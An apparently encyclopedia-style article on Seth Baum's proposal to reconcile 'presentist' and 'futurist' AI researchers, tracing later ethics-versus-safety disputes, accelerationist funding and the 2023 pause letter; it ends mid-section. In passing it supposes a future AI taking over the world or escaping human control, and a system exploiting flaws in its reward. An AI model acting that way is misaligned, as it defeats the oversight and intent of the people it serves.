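# Strategies for reconciling presentist and futurist factions in AI

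## The dispute the strategies were meant to end

Between about 2014 and 2017, experts in artificial intelligence (AI) argued in public over whether to focus on the systems that companies and governments were already using or on far more capable systems that might arrive decades later. Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the dispute wasted effort and proposed that both sides turn to work that each already had its own reasons to want.

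In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) wrote that futurists think attention should go to "the potential for radically transformative long-term AI", while presentists think it should go to "existing and near-term AI". In a plain-language summary of the paper, Baum explained near-term AI as AI that already exists or that someone could build within a few years. Long-term AI meant mainly systems that could equal or exceed human cognition, including superintelligence, a machine smarter than people across a wide range of tasks.

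The two claims are compatible, and Baum said that some experts accepted both. He called the division a generalisation and allowed that a few experts might accept neither. The claims conflict only when attention, money or talent is scarce and someone has to set priorities. Neither claim is about whether AI helps or harms people, so each faction could include members who had very little in common.

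### How the parties formed

Baum traced the futurists to the first decades of AI research, when pioneers such as Marvin Minsky expected machines to soon think at a human level. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

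The early predictions failed, and the field entered a quiet period called the AI winter. Most researchers gave up on general intelligence and built narrow systems for particular jobs. Baum dated the presentist faction from this retreat. "Mainstream" AI came to mean narrow work and a certain distaste for talk about the far future.

Two developments of the 2010s brought the old division back into view. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, suddenly worked well enough for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. It gave presentists real products to build or worry about, and it also made the futurists' long-range forecasts look less silly. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about how a superintelligent machine might escape human control. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar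 fears. According to Baum, the futurists' sudden respectability provoked a presentist backlash.

### Ng, Crawford and Etzioni

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark of the backlash in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He could see no realistic path from the software his colleagues were writing to anything malign, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation systems had by then processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng said evil AI might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that."

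Ng's point was that nobody can do anything useful about overpopulation on Mars yet, though it would matter a great deal to people living there. Baum, who cited a version of the remark that appeared in *Wired* in May 2015, read it a little differently and took him to be calling the subject unimportant. Ng was also worried about jobs in the present, and he paired that worry with the Mars comparison again at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. A year later he went further, saying that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious matter of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

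Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made a related accusation in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an opinion article in the *New York Times* of 26 June 2016 (Crawford, 2016). She complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant sexism, racism and other discrimination built into machine-learning systems. One of her examples was software that assesses criminal defendants in the United States, where racial bias led to harsher sentences for African Americans. Baum quoted her opening at length as representative of the presentist reaction.

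Her article contains two separate complaints. The first, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) takes attention or resources away from present harms. Researchers later tested this empirical claim. The second is about whose danger counts, which measuring attention could not settle. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men", for whom an artificial apex predator might well be the biggest threat. For people who already faced marginalisation or bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

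The US government leaned towards the presentists. The White House sponsored a series of events on AI in 2016. Baum cited an account from the Future of Life Institute, a futurist organisation, that said many speakers put short-term concerns ahead of artificial general intelligence. The White House published its report on 12 October. Eight days later, *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research*, in which Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems.

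The most detailed exchange began on 20 September 2016, when Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni said anything that far off was beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that these researchers did not consider superintelligence a threat.

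In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to almost every step of Etzioni's argument. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked researchers only about timing, whereas Bostrom had also asked about danger. In Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. The two surveys were also consistent on timing, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had placed a 50 percent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question, and was startled to find his answer counted as evidence that he was not worried.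 He and Dafoe wrote that the same logic would lead people to ignore climate change.

The futurists were plainly right that a long wait does not make a danger small, and some of them had said from the start that they were not predicting the early arrival of human-level machines. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presented the case of two advocates who expected such machines later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making the machines safe would take several decades of work.

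Etzioni replied on 2 November, the day the rebuttal appeared. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details. The date question had probably been a poor guide to his opinion anyway. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) had quoted him as saying that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", which is not an objection about timing. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) later argued that he and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now, and blamed the idea of two opposed camps for leading each man to make assumptions about the other.

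So part of the quarrel was misreading, and patient explanation could in principle remove that part. Crawford's complaint would survive it untouched.

### A column, then a paper

Baum (2016) published a short column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity, on 6 October, between Etzioni's article and the reply. He did not yet use the words "presentist" and "futurist", but he argued that nobody has to choose between the two kinds of AI problem when some actions address both. He named three: changing the norms of the AI field, technical research on safer systems, and government policy.

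He then expanded the column into the paper, which the journal *AI & Society* published online in June 2017 and in print in November 2018. Citations usually give the later year, although the argument dates from 2016 and early 2017. The paper added the names of the factions, an account of their motives, and a proposed realignment of "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, against "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake.

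Baum wrote that he was not advocating either faction's cause, but his background is closer to the futurists'. His institute studies global catastrophes, and the paper follows the method of an article he published in 2015, which proposed addressing long-term catastrophic risks by appealing to people's interest in near-term benefits. A suspicious presentist could read the proposal as another application of that method.

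### What each party wanted

The rest of the paper depends on its account of motives, since Baum needed to find people on both sides who wanted compatible things. He based the account on reading the two factions' writing, observing them and talking with their members. He ran no survey, so the account is best taken as an informed observer's sketch.

He found two motives among futurists. Some simply wanted to build a mind. Shane Legg called this "the grand dream of artificial intelligence" in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and the researcher Ben Goertzel held that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow AI and so needs its own research programme. People with this motive accepted that their work might have little practical use for years.

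Other futurists arrived at AI through moral philosophy. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. All human lives count equally, and that includes the lives of people not yet born.
2. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now.
3. What matters most is therefore whatever could change the long-run course of civilisation.
4. Some future AI could do that, for instance by taking over the world and killing everyone.

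Such AI therefore deserves attention even if it is unlikely to be built and centuries away. For people who reason this way, AI is incidental. They weigh superintelligence against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly consider near-term AI. Baum admitted that this conclusion can seem harsh. Biased sentencing software harms people today, but a strict futurist overlooks it because it may have little effect on the far future. He noted the irony that people can oppose racial bias or overlook it on the same principle of equality.

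Presentists divided in a similar way. Many AI researchers kept to near-term systems because they saw good science there, while speculation about superintelligence was untestable and faintly embarrassing. Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, described colleagues who avoided the subject for fear of "losing our respectability". They also remembered earlier cycles of hype and disappointment. This group did not consider the size of AI's effects on society, and some of its members regarded those effects as someone else's job. Other presentists, like Crawford, or Ronald Arkin, who wrote about the ethics of military robots, cared about what present systems were doing to people. They found a ready audience among policymakers.

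| | Drawn mainly by the AI itself | Drawn mainly by its effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Futurists** | Want to build human-level or superhuman general intelligence (Legg, Goertzel) | Want to protect the very many people who may live later (Bostrom) |
| **Presentists** | Want practical, testable, respectable research (Ng, as Baum reads him) | Want to end harms that existing systems cause (Crawford, Arkin) |

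Some people don't fit neatly into the grid. Ng dismissed superintelligence on practical grounds, which fits the left-hand column, but he also voiced concern about mass job losses, which belongs in the right-hand one. Crawford is harder to reconcile with Baum's theory. Baum supposed that presentists start with an interest in a certain kind of AI and move from there to social issues, while morally motivated futurists go the other way. But a person can also come to work on biased algorithms from a prior commitment to justice. Prunkl and Whittlestone make the general point that someone who believes in helping the worst off first will probably choose to work on fairness, whatever they think about the odds of superintelligence. Such a person starts from a moral principle, as Bostrom does, but it is a rival principle, so Baum's sketch understates how deep the disagreement goes.

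### From presentists and futurists to "ethics" and "safety"

Baum's names did not catch on widely, and by the 2020s most people described the divide as one between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study bias, accountability, labour and other harms of deployed systems. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing serious or catastrophic harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, so they were taking shape while the quarrel went on. Crawford's list of publications for 2016 includes a report that she and her colleagues submitted to the White House series, and a paper for a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats two conferences that began in 2018,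 AIES and FAccT, as the main venues of AI ethics, and notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own.

The safety community descends more directly from the futurists. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They say the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these philosophical fears into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in the reward it learns from.

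The terms "presentist" and "futurist" do not correspond exactly to "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) equates them "for the sake of convenience", using AI ethics for those who focus on immediate impacts and AI safety for those who focus on existential threats. But an engineer who improves speech recognition and thinks talk of superintelligence is silly was a presentist in 2016, and has no place in AI ethics. Someone whose only aim was to build general intelligence was a futurist, though that aim alone does not place them in AI safety.

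The division into two factions also misdescribes some of the researchers it includes. Part of the safety field works on the security of present-day systems, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an oversimplification to treat safety researchers as uniformly committed to strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. Ethics researchers can also consider the long-term consequences of near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices spread by current algorithms might do irreversible damage to equality. To accommodate such cases, they replace the single near/long scale with four: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Even writers who shared Baum's hopes were tentative about the division. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, wrote of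 "two seemingly separate communities", and Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, called the groupings "fuzzy".

The newer names also cover a disagreement that has little to do with time. Roytburg and Miller write that when a system does harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a product of institutions that encode old inequalities. Two people could agree on when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about this. The later communities correspond best to the right-hand column of the grid, the members of each faction who cared about effects on people. Relations between the ethics and safety communities after 2017 are therefore good evidence on whether those members could cooperate, but much weaker evidence on the researchers in the left-hand column, whom Baum hoped to win over.

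## A shared goal: AI for the benefit of society

AI experts had split into presentists and futurists over which AI deserved attention. Baum asked them to consider instead why anyone should develop AI. Someone who fought bias in sentencing software and someone who feared a machine takeover would then be on the same side, because both cared about how AI affects people.

### From time frame to motive

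Baum started from a very small agreement, that presentists and futurists both think AI is important. He admitted that this "may seem banal", but most people give AI little or no thought, so the two factions could at least promote it together as a subject worth attention.

Baum then pointed out that significant parts of both factions worry about AI's effects on society. They disagree about which effects to work on, but they can agree that the effects matter and that people should try to improve them. Both factions also include people who would rather concentrate on the AI itself. Baum thought this division within each faction mattered more than the one between presentists and futurists. He called the first group "societalists", who hold that people should develop AI for its effects on society, and the second "intellectualists", who hold that people should develop it for its own sake, for its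 intellectual merit.

The US National Science Foundation, a government funder of research, judges proposals on their "intellectual merit" and their "broader impacts", meaning their significance for society. Baum wrote that scientists often consider the broader impacts less important, since intellectual merit wins them grants and places in the top journals. In a companion paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Baum described a field focused mainly on making AI more capable, and discussed how to motivate researchers to choose designs that benefit society.

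In his *Bulletin* column, Baum (2016) had already given examples of work whose ultimate aim, he thought, was better AI. One was image and speech recognition, though he acknowledged that it has useful applications. He also included attempts to build superintelligence without careful attention to keeping it under control.

The four groups of motives that Baum found among presentists and futurists fit the new scheme. The old dispute divided presentists from futurists, which are the rows of the table below, and Baum wanted people to divide by column instead.

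| | Intellectualist | Societalist |
|---|---|---|
| **Futurist** | Shane Legg. In his 2008 thesis he wanted to establish superintelligent machines as a topic for scientific study, "even if just theoretically for now". | Nick Bostrom. Baum cites him on the moral weight of future lives and on the danger of an AI takeover. |
| **Presentist** | The AI researchers whom Nils Nilsson described as fearing for their respectability. | Ronald Arkin. Baum cites his 2009 article on ethical robots in warfare as the work of an AI researcher who attends to social issues. |

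Some of these placements are less certain than others. Baum inferred Legg's motive from two short passages of a doctoral thesis, and someone can dream of building a mind and still care a good deal about what it will do. Baum allowed for this, saying that societalists may emphasise the intellectual side of AI on the way to benefiting society, so ambition alone cannot show which column someone belongs in. The lower left cell contains no named individual. Nilsson's colleagues were protecting their reputations, and Baum connected this with intellectual merit by arguing that untestable speculation falls outside normal science.

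The sorting also depends on what people believe about their own work. Baum conceded in a footnote that all AI research arguably affects society, but for his purposes it mattered only that some researchers think they are working on the AI and nothing else. This is hard for outsiders to establish, since an engineer who improves speech recognition may want to help deaf users, solve a technical puzzle, or earn a promotion.

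### Crawford's passage, rewritten

Baum opened the paper with a passage from Crawford's *New York Times* article as an example of the dispute, and he closed it by rewriting that passage as an attack on intellectualists.

Crawford began with prominent people in technology who see AI as an existential threat. In Baum's version, prominent people say that AI is a major intellectual achievement that everyone should celebrate, "full stop", and the millions of dollars and the conferences that Crawford complained about go to the science of AI. Baum replaces her "hand-wringing" about the far future with "intellectual triumphalism", which he calls a distraction from the problems that AI creates for society. He lists inequality at work, at home and in the courts first, as Crawford did, followed by the safety of medical products and self-driving cars, the ethics of military AI, and finally "some chance"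 that AI threatens human existence.

In his version, Baum kept Crawford's concern about inequality and her accusation that a fashionable attitude distracts people from real problems. He dropped her mentions of Elon Musk and Bostrom and her sentence about the sexism and racism that people build into machine-learning systems. He also reversed her central claim that worry about superintelligence was the distraction, making superintelligence one of the problems from which people are distracted.

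Her complaint about money also disappeared. In the rewritten passage, the funds go to people outside the new faction, so no member has taken anything from another.

Baum also lost a point from a part of Crawford's article that he had not quoted, which makes the loss easier to miss. In the closing lines reproduced by Boing Boing, Crawford asked for attention to "communities that have less power". Baum wrote about problems for society and asked for attention from "society as a whole", which left out her complaint about whose danger counts.

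Futurists who think that only civilisation-changing AI matters would also have to accept a passage that lists the end of humanity after self-driving cars. Unlike Crawford, though, they could sign it without withdrawing anything they had said.

### What a goal this broad can settle

Hardly anyone would oppose the goal of making AI benefit society. In January 2015 the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg signed an open letter calling for a stronger focus on socially beneficial AI. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, conceded that the request might seem odd, since "who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" He answered that AI research, like research in many other fields, had traditionally had a different focus.

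That is a fair defence of the goal as a message to the whole field. Researchers who have never thought of social effects as part of their job may start to do so if enough colleagues expect it. But the goal doesn't help people who already accept it settle their disagreements. Suppose a government can pay for one new expert. One adviser wants someone to inspect sentencing software, and another wants someone to study how to keep very capable systems under control. Both advisers are societalists. An entrepreneur who hopes to build superintelligence as fast as possible to cure diseases is also a societalist, although both advisers might well agree that somebody should stop him.

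Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, borrowed a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls that explains the difficulty. A "concept", such as justice, is an abstract idea that nearly everyone accepts, and a "conception" is one account of what that idea requires. People who share a concept can hold rival conceptions of it. Bristow and colleagues applied this distinction to AI safety, but it also fits Baum's goal. They found that the safety community's research agenda expresses mainly utilitarian values, which favor protecting the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics community tends to put first the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. The two groups therefore mean different things by "benefit society", and evidence about AI would not resolve that difference.

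Baum wrote that societalists will always disagree about which effects to focus on, and that this is "normal ethical and political debate". Politicians with different aims look for shared interests, trade favours and compromise, and he saw no reason why people who disagree about AI could not do the same. He thought the best opportunities would be those where presentists and futurists already wanted the same thing, as with the three kinds of action in his column, because nobody would have to sacrifice anything.

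How far this answer works depends on what people are bargaining over. Each faction's indifference to the other's concerns causes much offence, but it also makes some bargains easier. A strict futurist, who regards the details of near-term AI as trivial, gives up almost nothing by supporting a law on biased sentencing software, and can offer that support in return for help with something they do care about. A presentist who thinks superintelligence is centuries away might be equally relaxed about a clause on advanced AI, unless they think the clause itself feeds the hype.

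The two factions still compete for grants, staff posts and legislators' time, since whatever one receives, the other does without. They could split these resources, but to agree on the shares they would have to return to the question that Baum hoped to set aside.

Later events suggest that they did return to it. In the 2020s many people adopted "responsible AI" as a name for all work on making AI safe, ethical and beneficial, which is close to what Baum meant by societalism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term this way and describe the conflict between safety and ethics researchers as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. All the parties to that struggle care about society. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language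 model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that the letter also drew deeply felt criticism from researchers who were trying to reduce AI's risks to society. These critics thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored harms that the industry was already causing. Roytburg and Miller wrote in December 2025 that the divide had become more explicit.

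Stating a shared goal can hide this kind of disagreement without reducing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences and standards meetings where the two communities state their priorities on parallel panels and never discuss the conflict between them. They call this "compartmentalized coexistence". It can help a broad coalition present a united front to regulators without first settling its philosophical differences. But problems that need both kinds of expertise can go unstudied, and each community may reinvent tools that the other already has.

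Baum's realignment therefore brings back the old dispute under a new name, though on somewhat better terms. In 2016 Crawford was telling futurists that their subject was a distraction. As a fellow societalist, she would be arguing with them over how to divide a budget, but she would first have to accept that they were entitled to part of it. She had refused to accept this, and the new name gave her no reason to change her mind.

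### Four dimensions and no factions

In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that researchers have different priorities and sometimes disagree fundamentally, but they thought "near-term" and "long-term" described the difference poorly. Each label combines several properties, and writers switch between them without noticing. For instance, one guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated these properties into four dimensions: capabilities (how advanced the AI is), impacts (how far off its effects are), certainty (how well people understand those effects) and extremity (how large they are).

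Each dimension is a scale, and a researcher can fall anywhere on it. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought certainty and extremity were better understood as reasons for choosing a subject. Someone who wants firm evidence will tend to choose current systems, while someone who wants the highest stakes will have to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed both of Baum's core claims, the presentist and the futurist, under capabilities, so on their reading he had named his factions after one dimension and left the other three unstated.

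Crawford's sentencing example shows how the separation works. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high risk. Such errors might also have the "very long-lasting" effects on inequality that Prunkl and Whittlestone asked about, and this possible harm differs from the immediate one on three of the four dimensions:

| | A defendant whom the software misjudges now | Lasting inequality after years of such errors |
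|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Current software | The same software |
| **Impacts** | Immediate | Decades away, or longer |
| **Certainty** | High, because journalists have measured the errors | Low, because how it would happen and how long it would last are conjecture |
| **Extremity** | Grave for the defendant, small on the scale of civilisation | Possibly very large |

Anyone who sorts issues by the kind of AI involved would call both columns near-term, and a futurist would probably pass over both. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that this way of sorting leads researchers to overlook the long-term effects of current AI, which they said were the focus of most of their own work. When they plotted research groups by capabilities and impacts, they put the AI Now Institute, which studied the social effects of AI, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the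 Governance of AI at Oxford, which people usually considered a long-term institution, studied far-off effects of AI at every level of capability, including today's. Whittlestone later collaborated on *A survey of the potential long term impacts of AI*, which covers five areas where AI might have lasting effects: science, cooperation, power, values, and the ways people form beliefs.

In 2020 *Link and commentary beyond near and long term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with the far future write, welcomed the four dimensions but disputed the sentencing example. Its author could not see how current algorithms would cause very long-lasting injustice. In discussions of the far future, the author took "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and suspected that Prunkl and Whittlestone meant something more like decades. If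 so, the author would not be very concerned if their questions received little attention. But the author had not spent much time on the subject and was willing to change position if someone could describe a mechanism by which the effects would last.

The two sides still disagreed after this exchange, but much less than Crawford and the people she criticised. They disagreed about how long one kind of harm lasts and what would make it last, which are questions a historian or a sociologist could help answer. Nobody had to join the other camp or drop a label first. The commentary also argued, against an inference readers might draw from the paper, that someone who puts the worst off first might still choose to work on existential risk, depending on their other beliefs. If so, a moral principle alone does not determine which camp someone belongs to.

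Research on political conflict cited by Bristow and colleagues gives a more general reason to be wary of a new pair of names. It found that destructive conflict is more likely when people's opinions sort them into mutually exclusive groups. People who agree with their opponents on some questions help each side understand the other. Baum's scheme has some merit by this standard, since his columns cut across the existing rows and give every presentist some futurist allies. But the benefit would last only as long as people kept both divisions in mind. If the new names had replaced the old ones, AI experts would again have been split into two camps, with intellectualists as the opponents.

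Still, the dimensions do less than Baum was attempting. They do not determine how a grant should be spent or give anyone a reason to be generous. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say exactly what they mean by "near-term" and "long-term", state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand other people's, all of which depends on goodwill. Their method is also for people already in the discussion, while Baum was trying to decide who belonged in it. They were writing about a community that they defined by its aim of making AI safe and beneficial for humanity, so everyone in it was already a societalist in Baum's sense.

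Old categories are also hard to give up. A favorable summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* agreed that the divide was artificial and kept people from noticing relevant work in the other group. But it then praised the paper for its "helpful distinction between near- and long-term" and defined each term, restoring the two labels that Prunkl and Whittlestone had tried to break down. It also listed "race relations" among the long-term issues, where the paper's term was "race dynamics", which in AI policy usually refers to companies or countries racing to build a technology first.

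Baum later distinguished near-term from long-term AI along several dimensions. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) lists six, which are the AI's date, its feasibility, how certain people can be about it, its capability, its impacts and its urgency. Baum wrote that presentists tend to stress feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists stress capability and impact. He also gave an example that doesn't fit a simple timeline. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s, so a targeting algorithm installed today could still be in use decades from now and would still count as "near-term AI".

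Baum used these distinctions to look for a subject that both factions might have their own reasons to care about, and suggested medium-term AI, which falls between the two factions' concerns. Current AI cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, he wrote, but medium-term AI might, so a presentist who cares about weapons that select their own targets has a reason to look further ahead. Futurists have a reason to look nearer because, if people ever build human-level AI, they will design the first one during the medium term. Baum acknowledged that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too obscure for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. He said it ultimately mattered whether actual presentists and futurists would find common ground there, but he had not yet asked them.

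## A shared opponent: who it was and who joined against it

Baum's realignment gave presentists and futurists a shared goal and a shared opponent, the intellectualists, who build AI for its own sake. A common opponent can often hold an alliance together when its members lack a common ideal, though Baum said little about how the opposition would work.

Suppose a trade unionist expects a company's new product to put her members out of work, and a researcher expects the product's successor to escape human control. Both want the company to slow down, or at least to answer to somebody, so they can sign the same petition even if they disagree about nearly everything else, including what a good future would be.

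The members of such an alliance have to name the same opponent, and each must believe that the other is really against it. A unionist who blames the company and a researcher who blames a rival government will soon make incompatible demands. Even if they both blame the company, the unionist will soon stop trusting the researcher if she learns that he takes its money or hopes it will win.

### Baum's choice of opponent

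Intellectualists were a weak choice of shared opponent, partly because nobody could say who they were. Baum named none when he rewrote Crawford's passage. He also didn't really want to fight them. He hoped to make it normal for AI researchers to seek to benefit society, so every intellectualist was a possible recruit, and he expected resistance to shrink as more of them were persuaded. That is a sensible way to treat colleagues, but it gives two hostile factions little reason to work together.

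Each faction would also have had to turn on some of its own members, since Baum found intellectualists in both.

The larger problem is that Baum's scheme leaves out the profit motive, so a company that develops AI for profit belongs to neither of his new factions. He mentioned the private sector only to say that its salaries make it hard for government to attract AI experts. But curiosity and profit are hard to separate in practice. Shane Legg, whose thesis gave Baum his example of the wish to build a mind, had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

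Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified the market as the shared opponent, where Baum had identified intellectual curiosity. A company's profits depend more on what its systems can do than on how carefully it restrains them, so competition favours capability over caution. Roytburg and Miller found no alliance among everyone who cares about preventing harm to counter this pressure, although they thought one might be expected.

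### Companies and accelerationists

*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued directly that corporate developers were the common opponent. It objected to blaming humanity in general for dangerous AI when a very small number of companies seemed to be driving its development. It also argued that governments and civil society had curbed corporate power before, citing examples from colonial-era companies to the American trust-busting of the Progressive Era and postwar Germany.

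By 2026 the opponents of AI regulation were an identifiable group with their own political fund. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, describes "effective accelerationists", who believe that AI will bring medical advances and higher living standards and want to speed it up. The "tech right" shares their enthusiasm and adds that the United States must beat China. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded the fund, Leading the Future, which supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the fund and its network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

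These people are a much better common opponent than Baum's intellectualists, because anyone who wants binding rules for AI companies, for whatever reason, has to overcome their opposition. Baum's labels also fit the later dispute badly. Andreessen, for example, called his 2023 blog post "Why AI Will Save the World", and on Baum's definition someone who wants to develop AI for that purpose is a societalist.

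Both factions included people who had quarrelled with the AI companies they worked for. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written on the problems of large language models. Around the same time, a group of OpenAI's safety staff left. *We are fighting a shared battle* says they made up half the safety team and left because OpenAI was lax about safety.

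Gebru then set up the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to work independently of the big companies, while the people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, another company that builds large language models.

### Futurists in the laboratories

Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Baum offered the paper as an example of research that both factions could support, partly because Amodei reported praise from people in each. Within five years, Amodei was helping to run one of the companies that many presentists regarded as the opponent.

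There were other cases like his. Texas Public Radio describes Amodei as aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving, one of the movement's main funders. He now works at Anthropic and is married to company co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Transformer adds that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, signed the institute's 2023 call for a pause and then started his own AI laboratory.

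Outsiders can easily conclude that the people warning about AI are the same people building it. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* drew roughly that conclusion in autumn 2026, finding rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists "simultaneously ubiquitous" among both AI developers and those warning about AI.

Some critics go further and treat the warnings as marketing, or as a way to get rules that favour the biggest companies. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, gives a good reason to doubt this. Companies that wanted to spread the warnings would hardly discourage their own staff from talking publicly about extinction, yet the laboratories do, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. The most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak.

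But this only answers the charge that the worriers are insincere. A presentist can accept their sincerity and still object that they are building the technology they worry about.

Futurists have had the same argument among themselves. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the community into a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a camp that does not want to race. People in the racing camp typically say that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, so it had better be their company or country.

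The dispute intensified after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". In November, Vitalik Buterin (2026) disagreed with the writer Scott Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the position that employees who think their company is recklessly building world-ending technology should leave at once and tell the media and governments why. Alexander opposed this and wanted to keep open a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead over the others to make it safe. Buterin thought the plan was wise in tone but functionally the same as the openly nationalistic plans of people who want to accelerate for dominance, because in both the good side has to hurry so that the bad side does not get there first.

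If Buterin is right, some futurists belong in practice with the accelerationists, whatever they feel about the danger. A presentist who refuses to ally with those futurists would then be making the same judgement as many other futurists. But it would be a mistake to apply that judgement to all futurists, including those who quit.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described a wave of Twitter posts after Coxon's resignation that called AI safety a paid influence campaign, or a "psyop" that big technology companies might be running. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were doing much of the promotion because they wanted the public to believe that AI was best left unregulated. Two days earlier, Torres (2026), a harsh critic of Silicon Valley, had also written in *AI Safety, Explained* of an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation.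 In September 2026, a shared opponent thus briefly put Torres on the same side of an argument as some of Silicon Valley's defenders.

### The pause letter and its critics

The clearest early test was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, which has several features of an attempt at a broad alliance. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, which presentists could worry about, and then whether people should build minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. They said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. They called for a pause of at least six months, new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm that AI causes and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

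As evidence of the risks they cited twelve works from both traditions. Bostrom's book was there, and so was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on large language models over which Gebru had fallen out with Google. (It came first, though only because the list was alphabetical.)

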